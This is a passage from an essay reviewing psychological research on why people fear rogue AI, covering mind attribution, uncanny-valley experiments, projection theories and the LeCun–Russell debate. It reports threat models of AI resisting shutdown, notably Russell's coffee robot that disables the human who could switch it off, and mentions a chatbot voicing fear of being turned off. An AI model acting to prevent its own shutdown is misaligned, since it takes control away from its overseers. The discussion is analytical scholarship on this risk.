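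Machines can also do great harm without any plan of their own. Sienicki and Sienicki treat an AI with the wrong goal as one route to disaster among several. A criminal or a government may do harm with a system that works as intended, an organisation may deploy one carelessly, or competing companies may each release one too early because the others are about to. They also insist that every step from a first failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence. Mitchell worries most about fake information and about people giving AI systems tasks that should not be entrusted to them. She told Quanta Magazine that if people let these systems loose with access to a bank account, the effects could be catastrophic even if the systems were only playing a role.

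## How people come to see a mind in a machine

When Hinton told his London audience that a chatbot did not want to be shut down, he was describing it as people do when they say a car refuses to start. This is anthropomorphism, which usually includes mind attribution, or judging that a thing has mental states. In most psychological explanations of the fear of rogue machines, people first take something to have a mind because it moves by itself or answers a question, and then worry about what it might want. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people see minds in machines, but much less that this causes the fear.

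### Why people anthropomorphise some things and not others

People see far more of a mind in some things than in others. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) traces the differences to three factors. "Elicited agent knowledge" is what people know about human beings, above all themselves. They know much less about robots, so they reason from the human case when they meet something unfamiliar, especially if it looks, moves or speaks like a person. "Effectance motivation" is the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. For example, deciding that a laptop is in a bad mood gives its owner an explanation for a crash. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a later chapter by one of the same researchers, takes the term from the psychologist Robert White. "Sociality motivation" is the wish for company, which a lonely person may satisfy with a pet or a gadget.

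Epley and colleagues meant the theory to make testable predictions. For example, lonely people should see more personality in their pets, and people with a strong need for control should see more of it in an animal whose behaviour they can't predict. A modern chatbot seems to meet every condition, because it talks like a person, hardly anyone can explain why it answers as it does, and many people turn to it for company.

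The theory explains why people see a mind in a machine, but not whether that mind will frighten them. It also allows fear to be part of the cause. If a need for control makes people see minds, people who already feel that technology is escaping human control have a stronger motive to suppose that it has a will of its own.

People do not always dislike the minds they see in machines. In the experiments in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, people played games for money with bots. They were more generous to a bot that seemed able to feel, and more willing to trust one that seemed able to plan. A review, *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, describes a laboratory study in which 48 people watched a film while a robot brought them food, said the room needed cleaning and asked for help. Those who thought the robot was acting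 of its own accord helped it sooner.

Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024) looked for a link between anthropomorphism and dislike in two online experiments with 391 and 617 people, reported in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*. Participants read about a robot that could think and feel, or about one that was a simple tool. Their general tendency to anthropomorphise had no significant effect on how eerie they found either robot, although people who already disliked robots reacted more strongly to the one with a mind. An explanation of the fear therefore also has to cover why people who see a mind in a machine come to see it as a threat.

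### Berent's argument from dualism

Iris Berent, a psychologist at Northeastern University, argues in the Los Angeles Times article *The real reason we’re afraid of robots* that people understand objects and people by different principles. A ball that starts rolling by itself astonishes people, because they expect objects to move only when something touches them. They aren't astonished when Berent gets up from the couch and walks to the fridge, because they explain her movements by what she wants and believes. Following the psychologist Paul Bloom, she infers that everyone is intuitively a dualist, someone who thinks of mind and matter as entirely different, even if they know that thinking happens in the brain.

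A machine that behaves intelligently breaks this rule, since it is made of metal and plastic and yet seems to think. People find the contradiction uncomfortable. Berent argues that they keep their dualism and credit the machine with an immaterial mind and a will of its own, rather than accept that matter can think. The mixture of mind and matter still frightens them, and because people confuse being frightened with being in danger, they mistake their own unease for hostility in the machine.

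Only the first part of this argument has much experimental support. *Are You a Closet Dualist?* (Berent and Sansiveri, 2025) reports five experiments in which people sorted words as fast as they could. In the first, 32 students sorted words for body parts, such as "hand", faster when the category "body" was paired on screen with "object" than with "stuff", a category for things like water and sand. They showed no such difference for words such as "belief". In later experiments, people responded more readily to mind words paired with "airy" than with "solid", even if they rejected dualism when asked. These experiments support Berent's claim that people tacitly think of the mind as ethereal, but they did not involve machines or measure fear.

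The rest of the argument is plausible, but Berent offers no experiment to support it in the newspaper, and there are other ways to resolve the contradiction. A dualist who meets a talking machine could just as easily conclude that it has no mind and is only imitating one, as many people say about chatbots. Berent needs to explain why people would choose the frightening answer over the reassuring one.

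Berent also appeals to history, and counts the golem among the creatures that "predictably" rebelled long before computers existed. But in the early versions of the legend the golem does not rebel. *Davinci the Dualist*, a 2024 paper from her research group, notes that dualist beliefs have turned up in many cultures, including small-scale societies, but differ between cultures and change as children grow up. If the fear comes from dualism, it should also vary with culture and age.

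Berent writes that none of this proves a robot rebellion impossible. She based her confidence that such scenarios were "nowhere in sight" on the AI of the time. Apple's assistant Siri, for example, listed the local McDonald's when asked for restaurants that were not McDonald's. That example is long out of date, but her psychological argument did not depend on it and would apply equally to harmless and dangerous machines.

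### The computer that could feel hunger

Berent's account depends on unease, and psychologists have measured how uneasy machines make people. Most of this research starts from a 1970 essay by the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori. He suggested that people like robots more as they look more human, until a robot looks almost but not quite human. Their liking then drops sharply, replaced by a cold, eerie feeling, and recovers only when the robot is indistinguishable from a healthy person. Mori called the drop the uncanny valley.

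Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that a human face on a robot is unsettling because it makes people think the robot has a mind. They drew on earlier work showing that people judge minds on two dimensions, agency (the capacity to plan, act and exercise self-control) and experience (the capacity to feel things such as pain, hunger and fear). People think that adult humans have both, and that machines have some agency but almost no experience. *Wall-E vs. Terminator*, a 2025 preprint, found the same pattern when 300 people rated pictures of 251 robots.

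For their first experiment, Gray and Wegner recruited 120 people with an average age of 25 at subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each watched a twelve-second video of Kaspar, a lifelike robot built at the University of Hertfordshire that had helped children with autism. Some saw its face, while others saw it from behind, with only its wiring and electrical parts visible. They then rated how "uneasy", "unnerved" and "creeped out" they felt, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), and to what extent they thought Kaspar could feel pain and fear, plan its actions and control itself.

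Viewers who saw the robot Kaspar's face reported more unease than those who saw its back (1.77 against 1.32). They also thought it more able to feel (1.71 against 1.30), but both groups thought it equally able to plan. The more feeling people saw in Kaspar, the more uneasy they were, whereas how able to plan they thought it was had no relation to their unease. These effects are small and near the bottom of the scale, and the experimenters knew which video each person was watching. The link between feeling and unease is a correlation, so people may have been uneasy because they thought Kaspar could feel, or the face may have caused both reactions separately.

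The second experiment dealt with that problem by removing the face. Another 45 people, with an average age of 19, read about a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray, and this time the experimenters did not know who had which version. One version described it as like a normal computer but much more powerful. Another added that it could feel some form of hunger, fear and other emotions. A third said it had self-control and could plan ahead and act independently. The third experiment, with 44 people of the same average age, described a person instead of a machine. Participants saw a picture of a man and read that he was quite normal, that he could not plan or make goals, or that he could not feel pain, pleasure or fear.

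| Average unease, from 1 to 5 | Ordinary version | Version that changed planning | Version that changed feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer | 1.22 | 1.36 (it can plan) | 3.27 (it can feel) |
| The man | 1.88 | 1.98 (he cannot plan) | 2.88 (he cannot feel) |

The computer that could feel made people far more uneasy than the others, while the one that could plan was about as unsettling as an ordinary computer. Readers did understand that it could plan, since they rated its agency at 3.97 out of 5, but this didn't bother them. The man who couldn't feel was also more unsettling than the man who couldn't plan. Gray and Wegner conclude that people expect humans to feel and machines not to, and that breaking either expectation is disturbing.

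One of Gray and Wegner's own results does not fit their explanation well. They asked 28 other people, recruited online, how well words for feeling and words for planning described typical computers and typical humans. Humans scored much higher on both, and the gap was about the same for each, although one would expect a wider gap for feeling if the explanation were right. Gray and Wegner answer that people's explicit ratings miss a deeper expectation about feeling, which shows in their unease. They may be right, but this expectation is then hard to measure separately from the reaction it explains.

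Only about fifteen people read each version in the supercomputer experiment, and most were probably students, though the difference was so large that chance is unlikely to explain it. A more serious problem is that a computer that gets hungry is a bizarre idea, because computers don't eat, whereas a computer that plans ahead sounds like a better computer. Some of the unease may have been a reaction to a description that made no sense. The experiment can't rule this out because it didn't include an equally bizarre claim about planning.

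### Planning robots and robots in nursing homes

*The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine* (Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments in which participants read descriptions of a new generation of robots. Participants again found robots that could feel the eeriest. But they also found robots that could plan ahead and control themselves eerier than robots that were merely tools, which differs from Gray and Wegner's result. Perhaps people take planning more seriously in a robot, which can move about and do things, than in a stationary computer.

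Grundke and colleagues, who used data from one of the experiments to plan their own, calculated that the feeling robot was more than one standard deviation eerier than the tool, which is a large effect in psychology. The effect of mind was weaker when Appel and colleagues told readers that the robot would work in nursing. Whether they presented it as male or female made no difference. The nursing result makes it harder to trace the unease to a fixed principle of the human mind, because a robot nurse that can feel mixes mind and matter just as much as any other robot that can feel. People seem to accept such a robot more easily when they can see what its feelings are for.

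Mental capacities other than feeling also disturb people. Two experiments with 335 and 536 people in Grundke's doctoral dissertation, *Head and Heart* (2023), compared robots that could read thoughts with robots that could read emotions. Participants found the thought-readers eerier. People are used to others noticing their emotions, but no human can read their thoughts, so the robot had a power over them that nobody else has. This unease is easier to connect with danger than unease about a computer that can feel hunger.

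### Whether the mind or the face does the work

Nearly all this evidence comes from written descriptions, and the explanation is weaker when people can see the robot. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) summarises a 2024 meta-regression by Karl MacDorman, which pooled the results of many studies to work out which of their features went with larger or smaller effects. A robot's appearance often affected how eerie it seemed more than any capacity to feel that researchers had ascribed to it. When a description of the robot's feelings came with something to look at, the description had a negligible effect. The uncanny valley is a claim about how robots look, and these results make it unlikely that attributing a mind to them is the main cause of the eeriness.

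Other experiments support the same conclusion. Grundke showed videos of robots to 559 people in one experiment and 396 in another. Aversion depended on how incompetent the robot appeared when a human was harming it, not on the mental capacities she gave it, as she had expected. In *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, Diel and MacDorman (2021) tested nine theories of the uncanny valley by asking 136 people to rate pictures, including faces, cats and houses with some features turned upside down. One of the two theories that did best holds that viewers notice when the parts of a familiar pattern are slightly out of place. It correctly predicted eight of the nine significant effects, and it doesn't require viewers to think about minds.

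Appearance also seems to matter more than mind when people judge the harm robots might do. In a study by Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, androids, the robots that look most like people, caused the most concern about damage to humans because of their looks rather than any mind that participants saw in them. *I, Robot*, a psychology paper, reports three similar studies with 55, 60 and 67 participants, most of them women of about nineteen, who rated pictures of robots. They thought the more human-looking robots would do more damage to people and their identity, because these robots blurred the difference between humans and machines. The capacity to plan or feel had no consistent effect of this sort, although participants who saw more of a mind in a robot also tended to expect somewhat more damage from it.

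Some evidence still supports the mind explanation. Yam et al. (2021) reversed the supercomputer experiment by taking away the apparent feelings of humanlike robots, and Jang and colleagues report that this made the robots less uncanny. They also describe an experiment in which people found empathetic virtual characters eerier when they believed that an autonomous AI, rather than a human, controlled them, though the characters looked the same. MacDorman himself thinks that mind attribution matters for AI without a body and will matter more as AI improves. Most of the systems that people now talk to every day have no face, so the written descriptions may be a better guide to how people react to chatbots than to robots.

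A machine that talks can also claim to have feelings. In June 2022 a Google engineer made headlines by claiming that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. The chatbot had expressed a fear of being turned off, which it compared to dying. Jang and colleagues started from this case in an experiment in which 193 students had a short scripted session with an AI counsellor. The counsellor disclosed nothing about itself, a little, or deep emotions. When it looked like a machine, students felt closest to it after a little disclosure and less close after a lot. When it looked human, their opinion of it generally rose the more it disclosed. A machine's talk of its feelings can therefore attract people or put them off, depending on what it looks like. The students were rating intimacy and trust, however, so their lower ratings do not show that they feared the counsellor.

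### Unease about feeling and warnings about planning

Gray and Wegner conclude that people are happy to have robots that "do things, but not feel things". Yet experts on AI risk mostly warn about machines that are good at reaching goals, and they make a point of saying that such machines need no feelings to be dangerous. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, needs agency to keep people from switching it off, but no experience. In Gray and Wegner's experiment it would correspond to the Delta-Cray that plans, which readers found hardly more unsettling than an ordinary computer. If the experts' warnings were a technical version of the unease that these studies measure, they would probably be mainly about machines that suffer, hunger or love.

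This contrast is incomplete, because Appel and colleagues found that people also considered planning robots somewhat eerie. An expert might find planning machines eerie and then look for reasons. But that unease would explain only a small part of the warnings, and it would not explain why they focus on planning, the capacity that disturbs people less.

Mind attribution works better as an explanation of the stories. Frankenstein's creature is lonely, and HAL tells the astronaut who is disconnecting it that it is afraid. Audiences may find such characters disturbing for the reason Gray and Wegner give, whatever they believe about real machines. The same reaction could also make people too calm about machines that don't provoke it. Gray and Wegner suggest that a planning computer causes little unease partly because people are used to machines with some agency. If Bostrom and Omohundro are right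 about where the danger lies, people will get little warning from their sense of the uncanny, because a system that plans well but has no face or apparent feelings will seem to them like an ordinary computer.

None of these experiments measured fear of a takeover. People can find a waxwork creepy without expecting it to attack, and Gray and Wegner did not ask whether the Delta-Cray would disobey its operators or harm anyone. Threat and eeriness may have different causes, since Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, found that describing an AI as autonomous raised perceived threat more than describing it as sentient did.

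Berent's account depends most on the step from unease to a belief that the machine is hostile. An experimenter could test this step by giving people the description of the hungry supercomputer and asking what they expect it to do. Berent would have evidence for the step if the people most unsettled by the description also expect the computer to turn on its owners, and if a less unsettling description of the same computer lowers that expectation. If people merely find the computer creepy, the fear of rogue machines must come from somewhere else.

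## Whether people read their own aggression into machines

The hostile robot may be a projection by the people who fear it. Critics who say so usually have one of two theories in mind. On the psychoanalytic theory, people see their own disowned violence in the robot. On the evolutionary theory, they know that clever humans often want to dominate others and wrongly assume that clever machines will want the same. Evidence for one theory is not evidence for the other, because the psychoanalytic theory requires a hidden impulse and a motive for hiding it, while the evolutionary theory requires only a mistaken generalisation from humans to machines.

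### Violence that people disown

Sigmund Freud brought the idea of projection into psychoanalysis, and later analysts, among them Melanie Klein, gave it a much larger role. Critics of culture have since used it to explain things as different as Nazism and teenage crushes. Psychoanalytic critics apply it to robots roughly as follows:

1. People have violent fantasies, hatreds and anxieties that they cannot accept as their own.
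2. They split these off and imagine them in something else, which analysts call a container. An unfamiliar thing makes a good container because people know too little about it to be corrected.
3. Without the bad parts, they can think of themselves as good.
4. The hatred now seems to come from the container and to be aimed at them, so they feel persecuted.
5. They conclude that they must destroy it before it destroys them.

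Scapegoating follows the same steps. A racist who would like to attack a minority comes to believe that the minority is planning to attack him. Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968) has an example with robots in Rick Deckard, a bounty hunter who works alone and kills androids for money. He thinks of the android as "a solitary predator", and the narrator remarks that this makes his job more palatable.

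The critics think robots in films are cold as well as violent because people in industrial societies also fear what science and efficiency have done to them. These people worry that they have become unfeeling and mechanical, and they project this onto the robot too. Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* soon after a war that had mechanised killing. On this reading, the Terminator is frightening because it combines a human appetite for violence with the calm of a machine carrying out its program.

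The critics think this also explains why superintelligent machines in these plots try to exterminate humanity with two-legged soldiers carrying guns, when almost any other method would be more efficient. They argue that the robots look like people because they stand for people. But there are more ordinary explanations. The Terminator looks human so that it can get past the guards at human hideouts, and a film with a fight scene needs something for the hero to fight. A studio could prefer an actor to a virus without anyone disowning their own aggression.

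### What experiments on projection have found

Freud's ideas have a poor reputation among research psychologists. Westen (1998), in *Scientific Legacy of Sigmund Freud*, reported that most researchers thought them absurd and obsolete, or at best irrelevant, though most clinicians relied to some degree on ideas descended from psychoanalysis. Westen defended Freud but quoted the critic Frederick Crews's verdict that there was "literally nothing to be said" for the Freudian system. The idea of projection has done better, partly because experimenters can test it without accepting the rest of the system.

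The clearest support comes from two experiments in *Evidence that projection of a feared trait can serve a defensive function* (2003). In the first, experimenters told some participants that they were high in anger and others that they were low in it. Those who were told they were high in anger then saw more anger in another person. Participants afterwards completed unfinished words, which people preoccupied with anger tend to turn into angry ones. Those who had been told they were angry and then had the chance to see anger in someone else made the fewest angry words. The second experiment used dishonesty instead. Participants who were told they were dishonest, and who could attribute dishonesty to someone else, described themselves as especially honest.

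These results fit the first three steps of the theory well. People faced with an unwelcome trait saw it in another person, and doing so seems to have helped them put it out of mind. Earlier experiments fit less well because researchers found projection only when people knew they had the trait, as in one that Feshbach and Singer published in 1957, whereas the psychoanalytic theory is about impulses that people do not know they have. Researchers have also disagreed about whether projection protects people's view of themselves, and several have looked for this benefit without finding it.

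In 1997 Newman, Duff and Baumeister proposed a simpler mechanism. People who fear they have a bad trait try not to think about it. The effort keeps the trait close to mind, so they are quick to see it in other people's ambiguous behavior. Someone trying hard not to feel angry, for example, becomes an unreliable judge of other people's moods. This explanation keeps Freud's idea that a threat to the self starts the process, but it doesn't require a container or a split in the self.

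The experiments also did not involve robots. Participants judged other people, and researchers measured what they saw in those people and how they then thought of themselves. Nobody tested whether participants felt persecuted, which is the step that is supposed to turn projection into fear. To find out, researchers could tell people that a test had shown them to be unusually aggressive, describe a robot whose behaviour was ambiguous, and ask some of them what the robot was trying to do. The psychoanalytic theory would gain support if these people thought the robot more hostile than others did, felt threatened by it, and then thought less about their own aggression. It would lose support if people who freely admit to being aggressive were just as afraid of the robot.

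### Films that fit every reading

It is much harder to say what would count as evidence against reading projection into a film. A critic can say that a cruel robot represents the audience's disowned cruelty, and a cold robot its disowned coldness. A kind robot also fits, because analysts hold that people project their good qualities too, as nationalists may see their own resilience in a leader. Psychoanalytic critics have also read the same robots as death, an unresponsive mother, and a son who returns to destroy his father, and they regard these readings as compatible with projection. A theory this flexible may still help someone see more in a film, but it cannot explain why the film has a murderous robot instead of a helpful one, since it would have explained the helpful one equally well.

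The same difficulty affects monster theory, which the medievalist Jeffrey Jerome Cohen set out in seven theses in 1996. Cohen treats monsters as products of the culture that imagines them. Tlili (2025), in *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, applies all seven theses to AI. For example, Tlili applies the thesis that the monster always escapes to systems whose makers cannot predict or contain them. Tlili words the thesis closest to projection as "Fear of the Monster Is Really a Fear of the Self", where Cohen wrote "a kind of desire". Both versions can easily be made to fit AI.

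Tlili's examples of fear of the self are also quite unlike disowned violence. Some people resist AI because they fear being incompetent with it. Others are uncomfortable when an AI system shows racial or gender bias, because the bias reflects their own society. But a system that has learned from biased data really does have the bias, so someone who sees it there is not projecting.

Critics could make their claims easier to test by looking at many stories instead of interpreting one. Psychologists have a method for scoring defence mechanisms in the stories people make up about a standard set of pictures. Researchers could add pictures of robots and check whether the people who project most in general also invent the most hostile robots.

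A cruder test is to compare dates. If the robot monster expresses a dread of scientific reason, it should have become more common as science and industry spread. *Frankenstein* and the golem's rampage both date from the early nineteenth century, which fits the theory. However, a rabbi creates the golem with holy words, and the story of the broom that will not stop fetching water goes back to Lucian in the second century. The broom is neither angry nor rational.

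### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

The evolutionary theory does not treat anyone's aggression as a secret. Pinker has complained that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Facebook when he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar case in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article for Scientific American. Put together, their argument runs like this:

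1. Natural selection is competitive. Among the often violent primates from whom humans descend, intelligence helped individuals to gain rank, and so to reproduce.
2. Humans therefore have both intelligence and a drive to dominate, although one does not produce the other. LeCun and Zador compare intelligence to horns, which are useful in a fight but do not make an animal want one.
3. People know intelligence mainly from their own species. They also know that humans have domesticated or exterminated less intelligent animals, and that technologically advanced societies have enslaved or destroyed weaker ones.
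4. They conclude that greater intelligence brings a greater wish to dominate.
5. They therefore expect a machine more intelligent than any human to want to rule, even though it has no evolutionary history that could have given it such a wish.

LeCun and Zador support the second step with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, whereas males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and females do not seek dominance. They conclude that the drive to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that people who seek power are rarely the cleverest. In a later tweet, LeCun noted that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves do have drives to dominate much like those of humans.

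These comparisons are good evidence that intelligence and the drive to dominate don't always go together, but they don't show that people assume otherwise. The remark about who seeks power even suggests that people don't, because if the cleverest people are seldom the most ambitious, everyone who has been to school or worked in an office has had a chance to notice. Neither Pinker nor LeCun and Zador offer any public opinion data on whether people expect a cleverer machine to be more domineering.

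### What people expect of a cleverer machine

*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine online studies with a total of 3,895 participants, all in the United Kingdom. Nearly all of the studies tested what people infer about a machine when they learn that it is highly intelligent. In every study but the last, participants rated machines on scales from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much").

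In the first pilot study, 331 people answered questions about AI in general. Some had read that experts expected AI to become far more intelligent than any human, and others that it would never match human intelligence. The first group expected AI to be more moral (3.20 against 2.57) and more trustworthy (3.80 against 3.26), but also more dangerous (5.08 against 4.05). In the second pilot, 374 people read about a fictional system called OmegaAI that had either found a promising vaccine or produced biological nonsense. They judged the successful version to be more moral and slightly less dangerous, though they may have been reacting to the benefits of a vaccine as well as to the system's intelligence.

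Myers and Everett then dropped the vaccine. In two further pilots, participants first rated OmegaAI when it was described as comparable to current systems, then read that a breakthrough had made it superintelligent, and rated it again. The main studies compared OmegaAI with a man called Tom, who had very low intelligence, had extremely high intelligence, or took a pill that raised his intelligence from very low to extremely high.

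People might call a clever machine moral only because it would know the rules, so Myers and Everett separated moral competence from moral motivation in their later studies. Moral competence covered understanding moral norms, predicting the moral consequences of actions and explaining judgments. Moral motivation covered wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever these were, which is close to Bostrom's definition. A participant who agreed with the orthogonality thesis should then have seen no reason to expect a more intelligent machine to care more about people.

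The results for the AI were as follows:

| Study | Morality, less intelligent / more intelligent | Danger, less intelligent / more intelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot A: AI in general | 2.57 / 3.20 | 4.05 / 5.08 |
| Pilot B: vaccine research | 2.72 / 3.65 | 4.39 / 4.07 |
| Pilot C: a chatbot, before and after a breakthrough | 3.22 / 3.46 | 4.06 / 4.89 |
| Pilot D: an autonomous AI, before and after a breakthrough | 2.68 / 3.12 | 3.92 / 4.81 |
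| Study 1a: very low or extremely high intelligence | 2.55 / 3.49 | 4.38 / 4.39 |
| Study 1b: before and after a breakthrough | 2.43 / 3.54 | 4.49 / 4.51 |
| Study 2a: very low or extremely high intelligence | 2.77 / 4.03 (motivation) | 4.60 / 4.49 |
| Study 2b: before and after a breakthrough | 2.76 / 4.51 (motivation) | 4.68 / 4.31 |

In the last study, participants used sliders from −50 to +50 to show how much a leap in intelligence would change an agent. On average, they predicted that the AI's moral motivation would rise by 14 points, its trustworthiness by 18 and its danger by 13.

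In every study, participants expected the more intelligent machine to be more moral, and wherever they were asked, they also expected it to care more about avoiding harm and helping. If they had assumed that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, they should have expected it to care less about others. People may well be reasoning from humans to machines here, as the evolutionary theory holds, but they seem to carry over a link between intelligence and decency. Yudkowsky's warning that projection can make people too relaxed seems to describe these participants better than Pinker's picture of the alpha male does.

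The danger ratings are less consistent. They rose with the machine's intelligence in four of the nine studies, stayed about the same in three and fell slightly in two, though the evidence for the falls is weak. The machine's initial intelligence may explain some of this variation. In Pilots C and D, the machine was about as good as existing systems before the breakthrough, and making it superintelligent worried people. In Studies 1b and 2b, it started out very unintelligent, and participants already thought it rather dangerous, perhaps because they expected it to blunder.

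People can see a machine as both more moral and more dangerous if they think that anything powerful can do more damage, whatever its motives. Myers and Everett suggest that greater ability makes a machine seem more dangerous, while better motives make it seem less so. In the slider study, participants who expected a larger improvement in the AI's motives tended to expect a smaller rise in danger, although the relationship was weak.

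The ratings of Tom raise a further difficulty for the evolutionary theory. If people believe that clever humans tend to be domineering, they should find a cleverer Tom more dangerous. Participants did so in three of the four main studies that used the seven-point scale. In Study 1b, for instance, the pill raised his danger rating from 3.34 to 3.98, though participants also thought it made him slightly more moral. This gives some support to the idea that people see a threat in human intelligence. But in the same three studies the AI's danger rating barely moved or fell, so people did not simply apply their beliefs about clever humans to clever machines. The slider study found the opposite pattern, with danger rising more for the AI (13 points) than for Tom (4).

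Participants also seem to have found malice easier to imagine in a human than in a machine. When Myers and Everett described the agent as very low in morality, people trusted Tom less than OmegaAI (2.15 against 3.10). Their explanation is that people picture an immoral man as cruel, and an immoral machine as not understanding what it is doing wrong.

In most of the studies, participants still rated even the highly intelligent machine below the middle of the scale for morality, and they usually thought it less moral than the average person. The studies test the evolutionary theory only indirectly, because no one asked participants whether the machine would want power. Someone could believe that a superintelligent AI would take over because it cared about people, as Williamson's humanoids do. Participants were also judging imaginary systems from short descriptions, and a description that praises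 a machine may make people rate its other qualities more generously. Myers and Everett argue that this cannot be the whole explanation, because changes in intelligence affected ratings of some moral qualities more than others and affected ratings of Tom and the AI differently.

### People who like hierarchies

Another way to test projection is to ask which people are most afraid. If people assume that others are like themselves, those who value dominance should be the quickest to expect it from a machine. If the psychoanalytic theory is right, the most afraid should be people who like dominance but will not admit it. Pinker, LeCun and Zador do not discuss differences between individuals, and they could reply that everyone has seen enough domineering humans to mistakenly expect the same of machines. Still, a strong link between valuing dominance and fearing AI would be good evidence for the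 first kind of projection.

Psychologists measure something close to this with a questionnaire on social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy and inequality between groups. Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues compared people's scores with their attitudes to ChatGPT, including the concern that ChatGPT threatens humanity's existence, in *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* (2026). Among 472 people in Serbia, men who scored higher had more negative attitudes to ChatGPT, while women who scored higher had more positive ones. In a follow-up with 112 Germans and 117 Serbs, different traits predicted attitudes in the two countries.

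Simple projection would predict the result for men, but the result for women is the reverse, and the theory does not explain the difference. Right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for order, tradition and obedience to authority, followed the same pattern among both sexes, which makes it less likely that a taste for dominance in particular explains the results.

Even the men's dislike of ChatGPT has other possible causes. Jovančević and colleagues had suggested beforehand that people who like hierarchies might reject the tool because it could reduce inequality by giving everyone the help that only some people used to have. Such people would fear losing their place to other people, whether or not they thought the machine wanted anything. The researchers had also considered that people high in social dominance orientation might welcome the tool for their own gain. To tell these explanations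 apart, a questionnaire would have to ask what people think an AI would want, as well as whether they like it.

### Russell's coffee robot and LeCun's brakes

Pinker, LeCun and Zador also use the evolutionary theory to argue that fears of an AI takeover are misplaced. When LeCun shared the article online in 2019, Russell replied with a very simple mathematical model of his coffee robot. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange, which The Next Web (2019) reported on 10 October.

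Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human in the same world has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, even though it has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct. Control is only a means of fetching the coffee. So even if machines have no desire to dominate, they may not leave people in charge.

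LeCun replied that he understood this argument but thought, much as Pinker does, that only engineers in a fantasy world would be both clever enough and foolish enough to build such a machine. He compared the argument to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true but no reason to expect manufacturers to leave out the brakes. His other answers were also mostly about engineering. He said the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that its builders would include a way to add new terms to its objective when it misbehaved. If it still went wrong, he argued, a second machine designed only to stop it would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

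With these answers, LeCun conceded what Russell needed for his argument about motives. He was now arguing that competent people would build a safe machine, and no longer that a machine would have to want to dominate before it could be dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, who moderated the discussion, concluded that the question was whether people could give machines the right values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success and Russell was not, because the remaining risk was to humanity's existence.

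LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent on the site as a criterion, to show that a company can correct an objective. Russell, who doubted that engineers would reliably remember to build in safeguards, took the same example as proof that a company full of clever people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. Both were right about what had happened, but Facebook's system had no reason to prevent the correction, whereas the coffee robot does.

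LeCun did address motives in one of his answers, arguing that goals an agent adopts only as a means are much weaker than those built into it. Otherwise, he asked, why don't orangutans try to dominate one another? But an orangutan that finds its food alone has little use for subordinates, so its lack of interest in ruling does not show what an agent would do if control were useful to it. LeCun's later comparison with office staff fits that case better. In his tweet he wrote that politicians and business leaders often have staff cleverer than themselves, most of whom don't want the boss's job, and that people will design AI to be like those staff. His critics replied that dictators have often begun as somebody's trusted subordinate, and that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a machine will have the temperament of the contented staff.

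In *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, wrote that he often agreed with Russell and Bengio and thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points, but found the whole exchange confused. Part of the confusion was that the participants moved between what a robot might want, what its best plan would be and what engineers would allow.

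Zador came closest to applying the charge of projection to Russell's own argument. He said that people focus on plans that involve killing because killing is one of the main solutions humans resort to, although it is uncommon in nature and probably does not work well in the long run. He argued that a robot with limited power would risk retaliation if it attacked people, while an all-powerful one could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch instead. This is a reasonable criticism of anyone who imagines that a machine protecting itself must massacre people, and human history may well be why that picture comes to mind first. Russell replied that he was also trying to avoid a robot that nobody could ever switch off.

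## Slavery, labour and conquest in robot rebellion stories

Zador suspected that people imagine machines killing them because humans so often resort to killing. A more specific explanation is that people who have enslaved, exploited or colonised others, or who are comfortable because their ancestors did, feel guilty and expect revenge from the machines that now work for them. Dihal (2020) gives the moral premise for this explanation in *Enslaved Minds*: human slaves were right to rebel, so intelligent machines might be too.

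The explanation combines guilt, the feeling that a revolt would be deserved, with fear that one is likely, and people can have either without the other. A slaveholder who believed slavery was right could still lock up the axes at night, while someone who lived off a distant plantation could feel guilty and be in no danger. A guilty master could free his slaves or treat them better, but one who was only frightened would want tighter security.

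### Masters who feared their servants without guilt

In the *Politics*, Aristotle calls a slave an "animate tool". A ship's pilot, for example, steers with a lifeless tool, the rudder, and a living one, the lookout. Aristotle then imagines tools that obey orders or see for themselves what needs doing, and writes that masters would not need slaves if shuttles wove by themselves. In *How Aristotle's Politics Exhibits Ambivalence Toward Slavery*, the literary scholar Kevin LaGrandeur (2015) suggests that people dream of doing without slaves because rebellious ones are so hard to control.

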